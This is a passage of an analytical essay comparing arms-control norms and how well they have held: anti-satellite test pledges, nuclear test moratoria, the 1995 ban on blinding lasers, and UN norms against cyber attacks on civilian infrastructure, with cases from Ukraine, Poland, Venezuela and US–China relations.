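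Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a better test of how useful these missiles are, because Russia had made no promise against using them. Ukraine depends heavily on Starlink, a private American network of thousands of satellites. Yet Samson and Brett (2026) found in *The Counterspace Surge* that states have used only non-destructive methods against space systems in current wars. They cite a count of 161 cyber operations against the space sector by both sides between February 2022 and March 2025. Destroying one Starlink satellite would achieve almost nothing, and an attack on American property could widen the war. These two reasons are enough to explain Russia's restraint without a norm.

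Debris would harm some states much less than others, which weakens the argument that shared harm encourages restraint. FPRI describes serious Russian thinking about "taking low-earth-orbit off the board" in a nuclear conflict, making those orbits useless to everyone. A government willing to lose low orbit altogether will not hold back for fear of debris. Since 2024, the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. In November 2026, according to Trevithick and Altman, German media cited unnamed military and intelligence sources warning that Russia might be close to deploying one. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed it.

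This evidence suggests that the pledge formalized an existing American practice and gave other states a standard to cite when condemning future tests. It may have made a test politically harder for India, which wants good relations with many of the countries that joined. There is no evidence yet that it changed any Russian or Chinese decision.

### Weapons in orbit

Competition has meanwhile moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026, the American air force secretary, Troy Meink, said the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that he did not say whether they physically destroy their targets or disable them by other means, such as jamming. The next day, the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks",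 which suggests they might be used against satellites that help an enemy on the ground.

In late October, China fired a projectile from its satellite Shiyan-33 towards a missile launched from Earth. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the first publicly known attempt of this kind. The satellite is about the size of an SUV and had been in orbit since March. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit, but two of its sources thought China had learned a lot either way. On 5 December, according to Altman, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the test and called the ground launch an attempt to hide it.

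A state that had made the anti-satellite pledge could still have run this test, because the weapon started in orbit and destroyed no satellite. But China has long asked other states to accept a treaty banning weapons in space. In May 2025, 17 months before it tested its own orbital missile interceptor, China issued a joint statement with Russia criticising Golden Dome, President Trump's plan to put such interceptors in orbit.

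The United States is building the same kind of weapon. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of Golden Dome and hopes for a first test in 2028. Two of Reuters' sources said U.S. officials also see the Chinese interceptor as a threat to American satellites, since a weapon that can hit a missile may also be able to hit a satellite. A working interceptor would therefore give either country a way to attack satellites, and the country could test it on missiles without leaving much debris in orbit.

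Meink says that the United States and its allies held back from developing space weapons for years, hoping others would do the same. He now considers that restraint irresponsible because China has been testing for decades. He was defending a new weapons programme, so he had reason to emphasise his country's patience. American weapons were also in orbit before the Chinese test, so the test cannot have caused their deployment. But his account fits what reciprocity theory predicts for restraint that the other side neither shares nor can easily observe.

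The pledge did not restrict the most valuable work, but it probably did not push the two countries towards orbital weapons either, since both had wanted missile defences or ways to disable satellites long before 2022.

### Halts in nuclear testing

The record for nuclear tests is longer than for anti-satellite tests, and governments gave up more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958, without a signed agreement, while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. The talks stalled over inspections because instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

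On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while the halt was still in force. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

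Other countries detected the Soviet breach at once, and Moscow had even announced it. The prospect of detection did not deter the Soviet Union, because breaking the moratorium gave it a head start that its rivals could not undo. The promise covered explosions but not preparations, which were much harder to see. The anti-satellite pledge has the same gap, although a surprise series of anti-satellite tests would bring a smaller advantage.

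In 1963, the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they went on testing underground. The Soviet Union tried another halt on its own in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

The lasting halts to nuclear testing began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union ran its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) also dates the French halt to 1992, but France broke it for a series of tests that ended in January 1996. China stopped in July 1996. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017. No state except North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon this century.

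The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty supports this restraint but has never taken effect. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China never have. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

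The halt has probably constrained the United States, since the government has spent heavily on other ways to maintain its arsenal, including supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. But the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, far more than any other country, so a general halt preserved its lead in data. China had run fewer than 50 and gave up more by stopping.

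In October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that it is the Department of Energy that tests the weapons, which it does constantly without nuclear explosions. People disagreed about whether the order meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and later statements by senior officials did not settle the question. Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race. By September 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had resumed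 explosive testing.

The accusations concern very small tests, the one part of the nuclear halt that is hard to monitor. Seismic stations can detect a normal weapons test almost anywhere, but a chain reaction equivalent to a few kilograms of explosive, set off in a steel chamber, may leave no signal that outsiders can recognise. Although the rule of no nuclear explosions is simple, a rival cannot always tell whether a state's experiments are just below that threshold or just above it. A false alarm could therefore end the halt. This is less of a problem for anti-satellite tests, because a test that leaves no debris does not break the pledge.

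### The 1991 nuclear pledges

The United States and the Soviet Union also made promises that neither could monitor well. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and battlefield missile warheads, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. On 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Within a year, they had withdrawn thousands of weapons from service, faster than any treaty had.

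Both governments wanted to do much of this anyway. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved in July 1991, so American artillery shells in Germany were no longer needed to stop its armies. After the failed August coup against Gorbachev, both governments feared losing control of Soviet weapons scattered across republics that were about to become independent. Still, each leader's announcement made it easier for the other to overrule generals who objected. If Bush had waited for negotiations, the Soviet government might have collapsed first.

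The promises worked best where the two sides' interests coincided, and the lack of inspections mattered more as those interests diverged. The United States cut its short-range arsenal to about 200 bombs. Russia kept far more, partly because its conventional forces had become weaker than NATO's. American officials have accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, but Russia has said it did. Recent American estimates of Russia's short-range arsenal have ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads because no outside inspector has ever counted them.

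## Blinding lasers: a ban agreed before the weapon was widely used

In October 1995, an international conference banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had ordered its first production batch of one such weapon weeks earlier, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. Unlike the test moratoria, the ban is binding, though it has no inspectors. Few soldiers had ever used the weapon, so it is unclear how much the armed forces gave up.

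### How a laser blinds

The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths from about 400 to 1,400 nanometres, on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. In the dark, a pupil 7 mm wide can concentrate a laser beam onto a spot about 0.02 mm wide, making the light (7/0.02)², or roughly 120,000, times as intense. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) gives a similar factor of 100,000 or more. The beam burns the retina, and a very short pulse can also send out a shock wave that bursts blood vessels. Even if the beam hits only the edge of the retina, bleeding can spread to the centre and block sight. In 1995, doctors had no treatment that could reverse the damage.

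Soldiers have little defence against a blinding laser pulse. It lasts billionths of a second, so it ends before they can blink, and an infrared beam is invisible. Goggles can block a known wavelength, but a weapon can use several. Binoculars increase the danger because 50 mm lenses collect about 50 times as much light as a 7 mm pupil.

Other battlefield lasers can cause the same injury. A rangefinder measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. A target designator marks a target with a spot of light for a guided bomb to follow. An anti-sensor laser jams or damages cameras and night sights, and a dazzler produces a glare that temporarily stops people from seeing. A rangefinder pulse that delivers 10 millijoules in 14 nanoseconds reaches a peak power of 700,000 watts. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder at an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash and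 lost the sight in his left eye.

These devices therefore differ partly in purpose. A dazzler's effect also depends on distance and on whether the target is looking through lenses, so a beam that only causes glare a kilometre away may burn a retina at close range. Some of the eye specialists and physicists whom Human Rights Watch cited thought nobody could build a laser that blinds people only temporarily.

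### The campaign and the cancelled rifle

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few governments interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction.

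The ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. In September 1994, the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed First World War soldiers blinded by gas.

The opportunity for a ban came from a campaign to tighten the rules on landmines. That was the main aim when France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Sweden pressed until the conference's mandate also allowed new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

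In May 1995, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapons that could blind people. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any. It had sent two types, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them. The weapon closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted onto an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 m). The Army described it as a weapon against sights and sensors.

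The Chinese arms company Norinco was more open about its ZM-87, which it showed at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. It said in its sales leaflet that the weapon could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and it put the range for injuring the naked eye at two to three kilometres. Doswald-Beck thought the American and Chinese weapons helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss the threat as distant.

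On 31 July 1995, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August, the Army signed a contract for its first 50 laser rifles, out of a planned 2,500. The next day, Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that the wording would let every existing American programme continue. But on 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna settled their text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle programme. The Pentagon announced the cancellation a week later, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

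When a government cancels a weapon already under contract, the sacrifice can show that a norm constrained it. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had spent $23 million and that the Pentagon was bowing to protests. But Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon also said the weapon had little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. The Army presumably knew about the backpack when it signed the contract five weeks earlier, so the new policy and the conference explain the timing better than the weapon's flaws do, although Perry might have fought harder for a more useful weapon.

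### What "specifically designed" permits

The protocol prohibits states from using or transferring laser weapons that are "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

Negotiators argued over the word "specifically". The American delegation said the word covered a weapon for which blinding was one of several functions. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use, and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to spell out the American interpretation in the text.

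The protocol bans only laser weapons "designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. States must take feasible precautions, such as training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. Britain and the United States had insisted that this duty fall on states because they feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face a war crimes charge.

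Doswald-Beck and Arkin disagreed about whether the protocol protects a soldier holding binoculars. A laser blinds the person looking through the binoculars without damaging the binoculars themselves. Doswald-Beck argued that such an injury is deliberate and cannot count as incidental. Arkin concluded that the protocol's wording protects only the naked eye. The reference to unenhanced vision supports Arkin, since a weapon built only to blind people using magnifying sights arguably falls outside the ban.

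The protocol also does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would require inspections, and the conference chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. A state can therefore legally build and store blinding lasers, just as a state that makes the anti-satellite pledge can keep its missiles.

Delegates also had trouble defining blindness. They used an eye-chart score below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. John Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries, told them that this test measures blur, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

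### Use before and after the ban

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reprints an ICRC statement that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before being deployed on the battlefield. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 states that had joined by July 2024. They include the United States, China and Russia.

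Militaries may well have used lasers to blind people before the ban. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 report in which the CIA accused the Soviet Union of deliberately blinding Chinese troops in 1969 and Afghan fighters after 1979. The CIA has blacked out the details, but a former Soviet prisoner of war said he had blinded Afghan villagers with a laser mounted on his vehicle. The military historian David Isby thought Soviet troops had probably used ordinary rangefinders. The CIA has also attributed more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties in the 1980s to Iraqi lasers, though Iraqi mustard gas, which injures the eyes, may have caused some of them.

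These cases also show how hard a violation would be to prove. A doctor can recognise a retinal burn but can't tell from it whether the laser was designed to blind. Large-scale use of blinding weapons would cause enough eye injuries for other countries to notice, but a few cases could pass for accidents with rangefinders.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Crootof wrote that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. That claim is too strong if it covers the allegations about Afghanistan, but she also found no violation by any state that had signed the protocol. Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had worked remarkably well.

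The protocol did not end work on other laser weapons. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, the surviving American programmes were defined strictly as countermeasures against sensors, whatever their original targets had been. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that a growing number of dazzlers might be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". American troops later used dazzlers in Iraq.

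Rival militaries have also complained about lasers in peacetime:

- In 2018, the Pentagon said that lasers aimed from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied it.
- In February 2020, the US Navy accused a Chinese destroyer of aiming a laser at a patrol aircraft west of Guam. It called this a violation of the 2014 code for encounters at sea, which tells captains not to use lasers in ways that harm people or equipment.
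- In February 2022, Australia made a similar accusation after a Chinese warship aimed a laser at one of its patrol aircraft north of Australia.
- In February 2023, the Philippines said that a laser from a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded crew members on one of its vessels. China said its crew had used hand-held devices to measure speed and distance.
- In July 2025, Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied.
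- In November 2025, Britain said that the Russian ship Yantar had aimed lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft north of Scotland.

None of these governments reported permanent blindness, so the incidents are not evidence that anyone broke the protocol. They are what one would expect if states obeyed the ban but made full use of the lasers it allows. They are still dangerous, because a pilot who cannot see for a few seconds at low altitude may crash.

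High-energy lasers, which heat a drone or missile until it fails, raise a newer problem. Israel deployed one for air defence in late December 2025, according to Laser Wars. In August 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reported that the American military had shot down three drones with a laser in southern Texas. That September, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the US Navy's top officer had ordered the service to get such lasers to sailors as soon as possible. The Navy wants one on every ship, although Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, expected this to take longer than planned.

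Many of these lasers use near-infrared light, which reaches the retina. A 20-kilowatt laser emits as much energy in half a millionth of a second as the rangefinder pulse described above, so even a reflection can injure an eye. The protocol permits these weapons because they are not designed to blind people, but states that use them must still take precautions. If the weapons spread, more people could be blinded by accident without any state breaking the ban.

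### Did the armed forces give anything up?

In 2015, when governments were discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model. Human Rights Watch argued that both kinds of weapon offended public conscience and could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and that states had banned blinding lasers early, in 1995, without hampering useful military and civilian lasers. It also argued that the stigma against blinding lasers may have restrained even states outside the protocol.

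Crootof replied that the laser ban succeeded because of conditions that autonomous weapons do not meet. Drawing on her own study of past bans and one by the legal scholar Sean Watts, she listed twelve characteristics that make a ban more likely to work, including that the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that others can identify violations. Many of these characteristics favoured the laser ban. States knew what they were giving up, could still use lasers for aiming and could often achieve the same result with dazzlers. She found only one factor that clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, the involvement of campaign groups. Militaries were already using such weapons, which could react faster than people, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether software or a person had chosen a target.

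Human Rights Watch gathered evidence in 1995 that supports much of her argument. After interviewing people in the American programmes, it concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. A gunner could not easily see whether the beam had hit, and apparently had to line it up exactly with a sniper's sight to blind him. Human Rights Watch cited these weaknesses as a reason to ban the weapon, but they also make the ban a less impressive example of restraint. Perry reportedly found little support for blinding among senior officers. The case therefore partly fits the argument that states give up only what they do not need.

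However, parts of the US military wanted the weapon. The Marine Corps ranked a laser for use against enemy optics and lasers 14th among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army wanted thousands of its laser rifles. Some experts at the ICRC meetings argued that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this prospect helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. The ICRC may have overstated how fast the weapons would spread, though. It told delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but the American version cost at least $85,000.

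Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could transform warfare, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but it does not answer Crootof's point that states are less willing to give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

Critics also question the moral basis of the laser ban. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law prohibits a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns him to death. An earlier commentary on the same site argued that advances in treating blindness could undermine the ICRC's claim that victims had no hope of recovery. This is a fair objection to basing a ban on current medicine. But the distinction between blinding and burning also made the ban easier to accept, because armies kept the more destructive lasers.

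### Bans made before anyone knows the weapon

A 2025 article in the journal *International Affairs* compares the laser ban with the 1868 ban on explosive bullets and the attempts to limit aerial bombing that began with the balloon declaration of 1899. It argues that a clear expectation of what was permissible in battle drove these early rules, rather than a clear understanding of the weapons. Campaigners could not point to victims of a weapon that nobody had used, so they compared it with something people already condemned, as the ICRC did with gas.

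An early rule can be extended to later weapons, as happened with bullets. In 1868, Russia invited other states to renounce small projectiles that exploded inside the body. Nineteen states agreed, but Britain secured a clause that limited the ban to wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s, Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded in the body instead. Other governments extended the ban to these in 1899, partly because the two kinds of bullet were so similar. Some also wanted to take an advantage away from Britain, which accepted the ban by 1907 because its reputation was suffering.

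The history of blinding lasers only partly supports the claim about expectations. Moral expectations gave campaigners their argument, but evidence about the weapon helped persuade governments to act. Sweden and Switzerland argued in 1986 that existing law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and most governments ignored them. Governments acted in 1995, after doctors had explained the injuries and two countries had weapons close to production or on sale. The article acknowledges that these weapons overcame much of the indifference.

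The article also argues that a failed ban can succeed later, because negotiators build new rules on old ones. The dum-dum ban supports this, but the theory is hard to disprove, since any failed ban might become the basis for a later rule. For example, the article traces the civilian protections that states agreed in 1977 back to the 1899 declaration on aerial bombing, although air forces bombed cities in both world wars in between.

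## Cyber attacks on civilian infrastructure: an agreed norm and the attacks since

Governments agreed a norm on cyber attacks only after several states had begun to use them, whereas they banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. In 2015, experts from China, Russia, the United States and 17 other countries agreed that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. The UN General Assembly endorsed their report on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

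### What states agreed in 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which the experts adopted by consensus that June, contains 11 "voluntary, non-binding" norms. Under the norm on attacks against infrastructure, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, had proposed a similar rule in a speech in Seoul that May. Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons had an expert in the group.

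The norm forbids only conduct that already violates a state's legal obligations. It covers intentional damage, so it does not forbid spying, or planting malware in a power company's network and leaving it unused. The experts did not list the systems they meant to protect, but encouraged states to publish their own lists.

Diplomats usually treat the norm as a peacetime rule, as Kerry had proposed, although its text does not include the word "peacetime". The laws of war apply in an armed conflict, and they allow an attack on a power station that serves an enemy's army if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A state accused of a breach can therefore argue that it was at war.

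The General Assembly endorsed the norms unanimously in 2015, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. A working group open to every UN member endorsed them again in 2021, and in July 2025 its successor agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that an old dispute continues in the forum between states that want to carry out the existing norms and states that want binding rules. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

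The forum held its first substantive session in July 2026. Russia pressed there for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The forum's specialist groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Governments have blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Many of those blocked were network operators and researchers, whose evidence could help show whether states keep the norms.

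### Attacks on Ukraine that spread abroad

In the December 2015 attack, the hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies, opened circuit breakers and then wiped the companies' computers. Engineers restored power by hand within about six hours. On 17 December 2016, malware disabled a substation outside Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. *DynoWiper update*, by the Slovak security company ESET, attributes both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group that researchers commonly identify with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

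On 27 June 2017, Sandworm spread data-destroying malware called NotPetya by corrupting M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore the files. The malware reached other countries within hours and halted operations at companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

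On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but so did civilians across Europe, and operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 German wind turbines.

Russia denies responsibility for all these attacks. The evidence on the first three is unusually detailed because an American indictment of October 2020 named six GRU officers and described their individual roles. None of them has stood trial. The British government judged it "almost certain" that Russia was behind the Viasat attack.

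The Viasat attack came at the start of an invasion, and the Ukrainian armed forces were a plausible military target. The earlier attacks on the grid were harder to defend as acts of war. Russia was supporting an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine but denied that its own forces were fighting there, so it could not claim a wartime right to attack without admitting that it was at war.

Since 2022, Russia has destroyed far more of Ukraine's electricity system with missiles and drones than with malware, but its hackers have kept attacking. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders blocked an attempt to use an updated version of the Kyiv malware against an energy company. ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributed to Sandworm, almost all in Ukraine.

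### The attack on Polish energy sites

Poland is not at war with Russia, which makes an attack there a better test of the norm. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the attacks were meant purely to destroy, and compared them to arson. The hackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the heating plant, security software stopped the malware before it could erase the computers. ESET, which made the security software, found that the hackers had tried three versions of the malware that day.

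Another attack that month became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how hackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators restarted the plant quickly, and customers did not lose heat. The hackers got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other.

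Investigators disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack overlapped heavily with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. ESET attributed the malware to Sandworm, but only with medium confidence. The malware and the method of spreading it resembled Sandworm's, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used such malware in the European Union. But Sandworm had usually hidden its operations in Poland, and ESET could not see how the hackers first got in. It suggested that another group might have gained the initial access.

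On 13 July 2026, the UK government blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Western officials identify Centre 16 with Static Tundra. The European Union made the same accusation and called on Russia to follow the UN norms. The evidence that Russia was responsible is therefore stronger than the evidence against any one agency. If the governments are right, this is the clearest peacetime breach of the norm, and Russia's own expert had accepted that norm.

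### The power cut in Caracas

The United States may also have attacked a civilian grid. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in Caracas while much of the city was dark. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise." RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the operation. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* cites a New York Times report in which American officials said cyber attacks had caused the power cuts.

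The physical evidence suggests that damage to substations, rather than a cyber attack, caused at least part of the blackout. *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield) describes photographs and videos of serious damage to at least three substations. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, quotes Venezuela's state power company as saying that the attack severely damaged two. CyberScoop noted that a widely cited account of a cyber attack relied on anonymous officials and gave no forensic evidence. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the CIA's deputy director credited cyber operations with helping to locate Maduro, which is a different claim from saying they cut the power.

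The cause of the blackout remains unsettled, but President Trump's comments about it matter for the norm. He boasted of having turned off the lights in a capital city, whereas Russia denies attacking power grids. Washington could argue that the laws of war applied or that its forces needed darkness to operate, but other governments could use the same arguments to justify a blackout at the start of their own operations.

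### Intruders who do no damage

Many of the intrusions that most worry governments have caused no damage. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war with the United States, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

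China denied this and attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware gang. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous American sources, reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present had understood them as a warning over Taiwan. In 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States had made similar preparations by placing malware in Russia's power grid.

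None of these intrusions clearly breaks the 2015 norm, because the intruders had not damaged or impaired anything. The Polish case shows why this gap is serious. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), hackers had been inside the large heating plant since at least March 2025. They stole operational information for months, which looked like spying. CERT Polska also noted that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by Static Tundra before. A defender judging the intruders by their record would have expected only spying.

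### The Obama–Xi promise on commercial spying

The United States and China made a more specific promise on 25 September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. Ordinary spying on governments and armies remained acceptable.

In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that breaches it attributed to groups in China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. The dates don't support giving the unenforceable promise all the credit. The decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and FireEye saw the steepest fall in the summer before the announcement.

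Several other things happened around the same time. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In August 2015, American newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from such theft, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate before his visit. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army, where some officers had been hacking for private profit, and at the end of 2015 he put its cyber units under a new command. Much of the foreign hacking moved to the civilian Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect. FireEye could count only the breaches it saw, so some of the fall may reflect hackers' greater skill at avoiding detection.

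The threat of sanctions best explains the timing of the steepest fall, while army reform helps to explain why the decline started earlier. The promise itself probably mattered because it let Xi make a concession without appearing to yield to a threat. It also gave the United States a standard for judging later behaviour.

The theft later rose again. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, the United States charged two hackers who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and American tariffs had reduced what China could lose by breaking the agreement. That fits the theory of reciprocity, although the new ministry hackers might have resumed the theft anyway.

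The promise also depended on a distinction that outsiders could seldom check. Stealing a jet engine design is acceptable spying if the air force uses it, but a breach if a manufacturer uses it commercially. In China the same state-owned company may do both military and commercial work.

### The list that Biden gave Putin

In May 2021, a criminal gang that American officials believed was based in Russia attacked the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days. On 16 June, President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Biden told reporters that he had also asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Biden was therefore threatening to respond in kind as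 much as he was appealing to a norm.

American law enforcement saw little immediate effect. On 2 July, the Russian-speaking gang REvil locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, an American software company. REvil's websites went offline that month but returned in September, when the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he saw no sign that Russia had acted against such gangs. In January 2022, the FSB arrested 14 people it linked to REvil and said it did so at Washington's request. This was a real concession, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine weeks later ended the cooperation.

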